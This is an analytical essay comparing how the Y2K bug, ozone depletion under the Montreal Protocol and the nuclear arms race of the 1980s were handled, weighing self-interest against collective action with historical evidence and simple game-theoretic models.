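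Some skeptics had said so in advance, which makes their case stronger. Three weeks before the date, *The Millennium Bug*, by the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999), reported on a survey of Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes resemble a collection of small and medium-sized businesses. The survey had found no bug that would have seriously harmed the university's operations if ignored until January. Anderson had also noticed that British companies were spending fortunes while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing, and he wrote that they "could not both be right."

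Quiggin also thinks that the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, as budgets and forecasts began to include dates in 2000, yet reportedly no critical system had failed. This inference is weaker, because owners of critical systems had been repairing them for years. The Senate committee also noted that, according to an industry association, about half of major American corporations had already experienced some disruption from the bug by March 1998. Most of these companies had coped without the public noticing, which does support Quiggin's view that the faults were ordinary.

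### What the comparison can settle

One reply, which The Conversation makes about South Korea and Russia, is that late starters used repairs made elsewhere, since suppliers distributed software patches worldwide. Early testers also found out which systems didn't need repair. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators, which engineers cleared after about a year of testing. In 1996, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected over $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the cost to a few cents.

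Quiggin answers that if piggybacking worked so well, Australia should have done it too. He may be right about Australia alone, since other countries would still have paid for the early work. But if every country had waited, there would have been no early work to copy.

A second reply is that the unprepared countries had less to repair. This is convincing for poor countries where power and telephone systems still ran on analog equipment. Quiggin points out that it is much less convincing for Italy. Countries with older software should also have been in greater danger.

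The third reply is that these countries did more than outsiders knew. Umpleby reports that when Italy's coordinator began calling the utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities without informing the government. The Cult Education Institute's *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a reposted news report, adds that Motorola paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy. In Russia, American and European engineers helped repair essential equipment at power plants, and operators ran some plants by hand. The evidence for South Korea is thinner on both sides, because Anderson relied on his contacts and the claim about patches includes no count of the Korean systems that received them.

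The International Y2K Cooperation Center estimated each country's effort by dividing its spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for its number of computers. The result was about $195 per line in the United States and $97 in Italy, but these figures cover only 1999, by which time the Americans had already done much of their work. The Commerce Department's $100 billion figure for American spending comes to about $580 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the real gap was closer to six to one than two to one.

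Unprepared countries also had more failures than the headlines suggested. Courthouse computers broke down in Naples and Venice, a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in eastern Russia without heat, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900. Thirty-two countries told the Cooperation Center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. But governments could not have hidden a collapse of the banks or the power grid.

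The comparison shows that Quiggin was right on some points. A country did not need to check every device, and fears about embedded systems were greatly exaggerated. In early 1999, experts predicted that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail, but by the end of the year they had cut the estimate to 0.001 percent. Small firms that waited were usually sensible to do so.

The experience of unprepared countries cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs. All of them shared software and suppliers with countries that were working hard on repairs, and none of the skeptics names a major bank that left its old systems alone. By Quiggin's own account, even Italy worked on its critical systems, so it is an example of limited repair. American shops that used the same payment software, CyberCash, provide a better comparison. Those that had not installed a free upgrade charged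 customers more than once. The upgrade prevented this error, but the damage was easy to reverse.

Waiting also works badly when a fault is slow to fix or hard to see. US government agencies began coordinated repairs in 1995 and were still making them in mid-1999, and a large bank could not have done such work in a weekend. The hospitals with the faulty screening software did not learn of the fault until a health visitor noticed how many babies were being born with Down's syndrome. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed advance repair, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of the money went to them, which no one has measured. Thomas and Koskinen are probably right that repairs averted serious failures in large organizations, and Quiggin is probably right that much of the other spending was unnecessary.

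### How a prevented disaster comes to look unreal

Later in 2000, 63 percent of the 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in one survey thought that Y2K had been mostly hype. The Conversation complains that opponents of climate policy and vaccination now cite the episode as proof that experts cannot be trusted. A successful repair leaves no visible damage, so people easily conclude that there was no danger.

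However, nothing visibly fails after an unnecessary repair either. Quiggin notes that a manager who repaired everything could always credit the repairs for a trouble-free January, while one who waited risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke. This gave managers a reason to overspend and, afterward, to defend the spending. Umpleby describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but didn't say so because he wanted senior managers to stay committed. A careful review could have separated useful repairs from useless ones, but Quiggin found no official cost-benefit study in Australia or the United States. *A precautionary tale* (2002) likewise notes that there was little debate about the cost, and that the usual answer was that it had been worth paying "just to be on the safe side".

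### Was it a collective action problem?

Most large owners of computer systems, such as banks, gained by fixing the bug whatever others did, so they did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1 percent of operating revenues, while a firm that did not repair its systems risked losing its customers or going bankrupt. No rival profited from leaving the fault in place, and nobody had to give up a valuable product.

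Joint effort mattered more for sharing information. The first company to test a device paid for the test, and every later owner could use the result free. Fear of lawsuits discouraged firms from publishing results, and the British medical devices agency refused to set up a clearing house for them because it could not verify the claims. The American disclosure law and the international network addressed this problem directly. They do not fully explain the falling cost of repairs, because software companies also had a commercial reason to build better tools.

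Firms also depended on one another. A repaired factory still needed electricity and parts, so each firm's repairs were worth more if its suppliers made theirs, as in a coordination game. Large companies dealt with much of this problem by pressing their suppliers to make repairs and helping them do so. Public confidence was harder for a single company to protect, because a bank with perfect computers could still run out of cash if frightened customers all withdrew their money. At least one bank did run out and closed for a day. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought loss of confidence was the greatest immediate threat.

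Without the councils, new laws and United Nations meetings, large firms would probably still have repaired most of their critical systems, because potential losses, auditors and existing liability law gave them reason to. Late starters would have had less help, and more local failures seem likely, but a worldwide collapse seems unlikely. Self-interest was unusually effective against this bug because, as a reader of the forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* observed, an owner who doubted the danger could set the clock forward and see what happened.

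## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

A company that released ozone-destroying gases did little harm to itself, because the damage took decades to appear and was spread across the whole planet, whereas a bank that ignored the year 2000 bug endangered its own business. Yet manufacturers have stopped making 99 percent of these gases under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has joined. People who believe collective action averts catastrophes often cite the treaty, but parts of its history support the view that they are averted by default. The country that used the most of these gases stood to gain from a ban even if no other country adopted one, and the company that made the most ended up supporting international limits.

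### The boycott of spray cans

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial gases that replaced older refrigerants, which tended to be poisonous or flammable. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history of the Montreal Protocol from the policy institute IISD, reports that by the mid-1970s manufacturers also used CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics.

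In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after their release. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift upward until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland took their finding to the press with help from an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. They warned that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott of CFC sprays. Producers bought full-page advertisements to dispute the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization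 of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

American shoppers believed the chemists. By 1977 demand for aerosol products had fallen 66 percent from its peak, according to Gill in *Lessons from Montréal*. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) suggests that they responded so strongly because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is a small sacrifice. The household products maker SC Johnson broke with its industry by advertising its sprays as safe for the ozone layer, and others followed. Oregon's ban, the first by a state, took effect in 1977, and legislators in 13 other states introduced bills of their own. Large companies began to prefer a single federal rule to differing state rules. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American manufacturer had switched away from them.

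Western Europe had access to the same science and technology but did much less. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while using CFCs in sprays for customers at home, and the industry told European governments that no alternatives were available. In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, ordered a 30 percent cut from the 1976 level in the use of CFCs in aerosols, which had already fallen by 28 percent.

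The contrast is good evidence that public pressure mattered, because price cannot explain it. The alternative propellants were so much cheaper than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch, with government support. European firms could have saved money the same way, but they mostly kept using CFCs. They had less reason to fear their customers, who were more worried about acid rain and chemical spills. Their governments also had more to lose, since CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency.

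### Deadlock, the ozone hole and a treaty

The American ban on CFC sprays did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or solvents. After President Reagan was elected in 1980, the government lost interest in further controls, and in 1982 members of an American delegation said that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982. A year later the United States reversed course and asked other countries to ban CFC sprays too. Europeans noticed that this would cost Americans almost nothing, and the talks stalled.

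In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to joint research but did not limit CFC production. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was falling sharply every spring, to about 40 percent below its 1957 level. Researchers at several stations had recorded low readings from 1981 onward but had not compared results, and a Japanese team had published similar data in 1984 without realizing what it meant. The British team attributed the loss to CFCs, though no one had yet proved the connection.

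The ozone hole was a warning that anyone could understand from a satellite picture, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the Montreal Protocol on its own. Governments had begun negotiating before they knew of it, and in 1986 an international scientific review concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses even without the unexpected loss over Antarctica. Companies were also making progress with substitutes. However, the talks had produced no binding limit before the hole was discovered, and they produced one within about two years.

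The hardest technical dispute was over whether to limit production or consumption. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated much of the text, describes it in an oral history published by ADST, which records diplomats' memories. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. Their companies exported about 40 percent of what they made, so under a production limit they could have cut exports and still supplied European customers in full, leaving other countries short. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European side agreed that the treaty would have to limit both. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

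Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, which was too little to save the ozone layer. But members had agreed to meet regularly and take advice from panels of scientists and industry engineers, and they kept tightening the rules. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. They have since extended the treaty to many other chemicals.

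### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, resisted controls for a decade. One of its executives told a Senate panel in the 1970s that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze on emissions but still maintained that CFCs posed no immediate danger. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a panel convened by NASA reported that the chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone was also thinning elsewhere.

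Sunstein considers the reasons for the 1986 shift unclear. DuPont had a reputation to protect, and CFCs were not especially profitable. The company was also ahead of foreign rivals in developing replacements. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly prepared substitutes and now wanted a law that would force everyone to buy them. Reinstein says that the British producer Imperial Chemical Industries did not have substitutes yet and that European negotiators were protecting its interests.

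The commercial explanation is plausible, but it gives little support to the idea that the market would have solved the problem. In 1987 experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would have paid that much more to protect an ozone layer they shared with everyone else. DuPont could make money from its substitutes only if governments removed CFCs from the market nearly everywhere, and it warned that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. The company's research also depended on the prospect of regulation. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, shelved the work around 1980 when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986.

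Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, shows how the treaty fared when an industry had nothing to gain from a ban. American farmers used the pesticide to sterilize soil and lobbied hard to keep it. According to Jehn's review of the treaty's history, they won an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by several years. Research had already indicated that a ban would not cause such disruption, and the eventual phase-out did not cause any.

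### What the United States gained by acting alone

Reagan's advisers disagreed about the treaty. His budget office opposed strong controls, but the EPA wanted them. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. The Council found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even by the industry's estimates. The Council and the EPA both expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165.

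The EPA also estimated what the United States would gain from making the protocol's cuts, with and without other countries. The cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion either way. The benefit would be about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if the other countries complied. The exact figures depend on how one values lives saved a century from now, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the benefit down to the cost.

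Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, an American phase-out was part of the default outcome, at least once officials had accepted the numbers. He adds that many countries cut their CFC emissions before the protocol took effect, and by more than it required. Oran Young, a scholar of environmental governance, mentions dissenters who see such cuts as evidence that countries acted voluntarily. But the early cuts are ambiguous, because a government or company that expects a binding rule next year has good reason to start now.

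Cuts large enough to be worthwhile for Americans were not enough to save the ozone layer. By the EPA's figures, more than 60 percent of the benefit to the United States depended on other countries. If countries using a third of the world's CFCs had stopped at once, and use elsewhere had kept growing by 3 percent a year, world use would have returned to its old level in about 14 years. It might have happened sooner, because some of the factories would have moved. *Governing the Invisible Commons*, by Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, also argues that cuts in America and Europe would have achieved little if emissions had shifted to countries outside the treaty.

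### How a trade ban brought in the rest

Many poorer countries had weaker reasons to join. Ozone loss is greatest near the poles, and the resulting risk of skin cancer is highest for people with light skin. In 1987 developing countries used only about a tenth of the world's CFCs, but their people wanted refrigerators and air conditioning, and CFCs were the cheapest way to provide them. Most of these countries stayed away from the negotiations. American officials made a special effort to bring in South Korea, which was industrializing fast, but its delegates did not turn up.

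No authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so treaties have to be self-enforcing. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the number of countries such a treaty can hold depends on the problem, and may be fewer than three for one problem but at least 200 for another. Negotiators can therefore do better if they can change the problem.

The Montreal negotiators banned trade with non-members, both in CFCs and in products that contained them. Reinstein explains the purpose with the example of a small refrigerator. The substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well, so a Korean manufacturer that kept using CFCs could have undercut American ones in their own market. The ban prevented countries that stayed out from selling such refrigerators to members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this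 risk of being undercut also made the threat believable. Trade sanctions often hurt the country that imposes them, which tempts it to back down, but here members would have been protecting their own industries.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model why such a threat becomes stronger as membership grows. The model can be illustrated with five identical countries that use CFCs. A country gains 5 if it keeps using them. If it gives them up, each of the five countries, itself included, gains 2. Each country also gains 3 from trade with each of the other four, or 12 in all.

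If trade has nothing to do with CFCs, a country that gives them up loses 5 and gets back 2. It is 3 worse off whatever the others do, so nobody gives them up. Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If k other countries have already joined, the payoffs are

join: 2(k + 1) + 3k

stay out: 5 + 2k + 3(4 − k)

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
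|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If all five countries join, each gets 22 and none gains by leaving. If none joins, each gets 17 and none gains by going first, because a lone member would get only 2. The tipping number is three members. With only two, a third country still does better outside (15 against 12), but once three have joined, the remaining two both do better by joining (17 against 14).

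The tipping number depends on how much trade is at stake. If trade with each partner is worth 1 instead of 3, a country wants to join only after all four others have done so. In general, joining pays once the number of other members exceeds

(N − 1)/2 + c/(2b)

where N is the number of countries, c is the net cost of giving up the gas and b is the value of trade with one partner. With the numbers in the table, this comes to 4/2 + 3/6, or 2.5.

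A treaty can protect early members by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a linked game with and without such a threshold on groups of five students. When a single player could start the linked game and trade was worth 3, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 of them coordinated well. When trade was worth 1, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. In other groups, the linked game began only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping number, and those players then had to cooperate. Some of these groups never adopted the linked game, but nearly all that adopted it succeeded.

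The real ban covered a much smaller part of trade than the one in the model. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the ban instead gained force because each new member shrank the refrigerant market left to the countries outside. Once the main producers had joined, an outsider could barely obtain CFCs unless it made its own. Members never had to impose the ban on anyone. Colombia did not ratify at first, but it could show that it was restricting CFCs anyway, and the treaty exempted such countries.

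Researchers disagree about whether countries responded to one another in this way. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates and, by Barrett and Dannenberg's account, found that early ratifications led other countries to follow because of the trade ban. An earlier statistical study, *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence that countries' largest trading partners influenced them. This does not quite contradict the tipping account, in which total membership matters more than any one partner's choice. But the study also concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did, which is harder to reconcile with that account.

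Financial aid also encouraged countries to join, which makes the effect of the trade ban harder to isolate. The original protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but this did not satisfy India or China, and India was planning to expand its CFC production. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional costs that poorer ones incur in switching. The fund complemented the trade ban, which made staying out expensive, by making it affordable to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2007 the fund had collected $2.27 billion, far less than the benefits the EPA had estimated for the United States alone.

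### Would CFCs have disappeared anyway?

In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues published a simulation of a world that never regulated CFCs, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. Compared with 1980, this world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Ultraviolet light in summer more than doubled across the northern middle latitudes, enough to burn skin in Washington in about five minutes.

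CFCs also trap heat. In a 2021 study, Paul Young, an atmospheric scientist at Lancaster University, and colleagues estimated that unchecked growth in CFCs would have added about 2.5°C to global warming by 2100. About 1.7°C would have come from the gases themselves, and the rest from plants absorbing less carbon dioxide because of ultraviolet damage. IISD cites an estimate that the treaties will have prevented 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it in the United States by 2100.

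These projections assume that production would have kept growing by 3 percent a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065. People who got sunburned in five minutes would have demanded action long before then, and some countries would have acted much earlier out of self-interest, as the EPA's figures imply. The simulations show how dangerous the chemicals were, but they overstate how much the treaty improved on the default outcome.

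A fairer estimate depends on which uses companies would have given up without a treaty. Andersen and colleagues report that only about 15 percent of the old uses switched to chemically similar substitutes. The rest switched to quite different technologies, contained the gas better, or turned out to be unnecessary. Where the alternative was cheaper, as with spray propellants, many firms would probably have changed eventually. But in refrigeration and insulating foam, the early substitutes cost more, and demand was about to grow quickly in Asia. Customers could not have protected themselves by choosing a better refrigerator, so CFCs would probably have remained in wide use for decades.

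A late response would also have been much less effective than an early one, because the most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years. Even if the world had stopped all production overnight once the harm was unmistakable, ozone would have remained thin for the rest of the century. The treaty may have mattered mainly because it brought in a ban several decades before governments would otherwise have adopted one in a panic.

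### The return of CFC-11

Members of the protocol report their own production, so they can lie about it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, or some 13,000 tonnes a year, although governments had reported almost no production for years.

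The Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, many of whom said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

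Verification eventually worked without relying on honest reporting, because instruments downwind can detect gas from a secret factory. But it took about six years to expose the cheating. Large parts of the world had no monitoring station near enough to locate a source, and scientists never fully explained the rest of the increase. The ban on trade with non-members did not apply to China, which was a member. China also had little to gain by defending a few small foam companies, so the episode does not show how well the treaty would work against a large state that deliberately broke the rules. The nearest precedent is Russia, which kept producing CFCs past its deadline in the 1990s. It stopped after other countries threatened trade restrictions and provided money to close its factories.

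The ozone layer is recovering slowly. In their 2022 assessment, scientists working for the United Nations expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the protocol.

### Why the design has not worked for carbon dioxide

The protocol has cut greenhouse gases by several times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set out to do, but nobody has managed to apply its design to carbon dioxide. CFCs came from a few companies and went into a limited range of products, whereas almost everything people trade involves fossil fuel. Barrett points out that two identical goods from the same country can have very different carbon footprints, so a narrow trade ban is hard to draw up, and outsiders may doubt that members would impose a broad one, because it would hurt members too. Kyoto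 instead punished a country that missed its target with a stricter one in the next period, which the country could refuse. DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product, but a coal company has little else to sell, and Sunstein shows that American officials expected Kyoto to cost their country more than it would gain. In reply, the environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) emphasizes that a far broader set of activities causes climate change. The design still works for a narrow group of industrial gases. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. According to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, that agreement again includes a trade measure that depends on a minimum number of members, and it won strong support from both parties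 in the US Senate.

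## Protest against nuclear weapons and the turn to arms control

American shoppers could punish CFC makers by not buying spray cans, but governments buy nuclear missiles and also make the rules, so opponents of nuclear weapons in the early 1980s had to influence governments through ballots, marches, legislatures and allied leaders. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Historians disagree about how much the protests and the American arms build-up each contributed to the agreement.

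An arms race can be a prisoner's dilemma. Each superpower felt safer with more weapons whatever the other did, but both would have saved money and faced less danger if they had stopped. The main American protest campaign asked the two countries to stop together.

### A proposal for both sides to stop

Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, began her career as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, she learned there that test ban talks had once broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three, and she wondered why the two sides hadn't settled on five.

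By the end of 1979, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and a treaty limiting long-range weapons was failing in the US Senate. American peace groups were already asking their own country to stop building nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Forsberg thought a freeze would leave neither side behind because the two arsenals were roughly equal. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* adds that she feared the next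 generation of weapons, which could threaten the other side's forces and so make war more likely in a crisis.

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organizations, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and only then enter elections. Impatient supporters put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980 anyway. It carried 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that voted for Ronald Reagan that day.

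President Reagan's military plans and remarks about nuclear war then drew many people to the freeze campaign. He planned to raise the defense budget from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986, and he told reporters that he could imagine the two sides using nuclear weapons on a European battlefield without a wider nuclear war. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) cites a September 1981 poll in which 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That fall, about a third of the country's voters could vote on the freeze, which was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine.

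Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that over 70 percent of Americans favored a nuclear freeze, but many of them were not strongly committed to it. In a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982, 60 percent supported the idea, while 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. In California, where organizers spent about $2 million on advertisements, the freeze measure passed by only 52 percent to 48.

### Votes in Congress and the campaign's decline

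Congress took up the freeze well before Forsberg's plan called for it. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution asking the two governments to decide "when and how" to stop. The White House lobbied hard against it, and in August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202. Supporters claimed the issue won them 20 to 30 House seats in the November elections. The recession explains those gains at least as well, since unemployment was close to 11 percent.

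The new House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The debate had lasted 42 hours, according to MacKay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*, and opponents had attached so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. The resolution would not have bound the president. Less than three weeks later, Reagan thanked the same House for supporting the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which had called for building the MX, a new missile with ten warheads (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate shelved the freeze in October by 58 votes to 40.

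In December 1983, the campaign asked Congress to go further and withhold money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviets also held off. Members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX, and many stopped supporting the freeze.

Events outside Congress also hurt the campaign. In March 1983, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile shield that let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous summer, partly as an answer to the freeze. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to trust Moscow. Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

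The historian Henry Maar sees that defeat as a disaster for the campaign. Cortright, who ran the allied group SANE at the time, thinks Maar exaggerates, because SANE and similar groups kept gaining members. But press coverage had dropped sharply after 1983, and the campaign never again drew comparable crowds. It merged with SANE in 1987.

### Fear in the White House

Reagan's staff took the campaign seriously enough to organize against it. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, led a group from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. Wittner writes in Boston Review that McFarlane told him in an interview that he had ordered the group's members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days, at colleges, before civic groups and on the radio.

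Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* draws on private staff memos from Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982 an aide named Red Cavaney warned that the freeze was likely to overshadow every public issue except jobs, and advised against mocking its supporters. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not win over much of the movement without borrowing the language of a freeze.

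These memos are good evidence that officials feared the campaign, but they do not show that it changed nuclear policy. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011) draws on many of the same files and concludes that the staff were worried about votes. They discussed using the abortion issue to draw Catholics away from the freeze, but never considered adopting the freeze themselves. In public, Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it.

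Reagan's language did soften. In April 1982, weeks after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. Terry Dolan, a conservative organizer, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. The build-up continued, but repeating these statements in public made it harder for Reagan to reject a serious Soviet offer later.

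### Money and allies

Congress had more direct power over the administration because it paid for the weapons. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles and got money for 50. Congress held up production funds in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) describes this as the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon. Members who voted for the missile wanted arms talks in return. McFarlane told Wittner that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name." After the 1984 election, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would not fund key weapons without meaningful negotiations.

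This is the best evidence that domestic pressure affected policy, because officials describe making a concession to get something they wanted. The freeze campaign's share of that pressure is harder to determine, because a separate campaign spent five years lobbying against the MX, and the original plan to move the missiles around Utah and Nevada also had problems.

Pressure also came through Western Europe. In 1979 the NATO allies agreed to accept 572 American missiles, 108 of them fast Pershing IIs and the rest slower cruise missiles, unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union was already deploying SS-20 missiles, each with three warheads and able to reach all of Western Europe. Huge crowds marched against the American deployment, and European leaders begged Washington to negotiate. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled that these governments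 were "scared to death" of their own public.

Reagan responded in November 1981 with the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviets gave up all of theirs. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes several officials who say its designers expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviets would have had to scrap missiles already in place in exchange for the cancellation of American ones that had not yet arrived. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the idea, recalled that his boss hesitated only because the Soviets might accept. On the night of the announcement, the diplomat Richard Burt jokingly told Mary Kaldor, a leading European activist, that the administration had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

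The allies then pushed for an offer the Soviets might accept, and in March 1983 Reagan proposed that each side keep an equal number of intermediate-range warheads. The talks failed, the first American missiles arrived on schedule that autumn, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The marches had changed the American offer but had not stopped the deployment.

### Who produced the 1987 treaty?

The treaty came four years after the largest protests, which makes it harder to credit the protests for it. Wallis, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, says in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984. He credits later boycotts of weapons makers such as General Electric and AT&T, and local laws that denied such companies city contracts. But he admits that there is no direct evidence of how these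 measures affected the nuclear industry, and the officials Wittner interviewed talk about Congress and allies instead. Wallis is right that the build-up as a whole went ahead, but he overstates the lack of change. By 1984 the administration had opened talks on long-range weapons and offered a compromise on the European missiles, and Congress had held up production funds for the MX.

The rival explanation is that this build-up pushed the Soviets into an agreement. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush said in 1992, crediting "peace through strength". The Pershing II missile is the best evidence for his view. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) says that it could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes and that the Soviets had no defense against it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later wrote that the treaty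 had removed "a pistol held to our head". Once the missiles had arrived, Moscow could no longer hope that protesters would keep them out without Soviet concessions, and it had to give something up to get them removed.

But by early 1985 the build-up had not produced a treaty either. The change was the arrival of Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce both the danger of war and the cost of preparing for it. Wittner stresses that Gorbachev also met Western activists often and said in 1988 that his ideas had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. He said this to an American newspaper, so he had a reason to flatter his audience.

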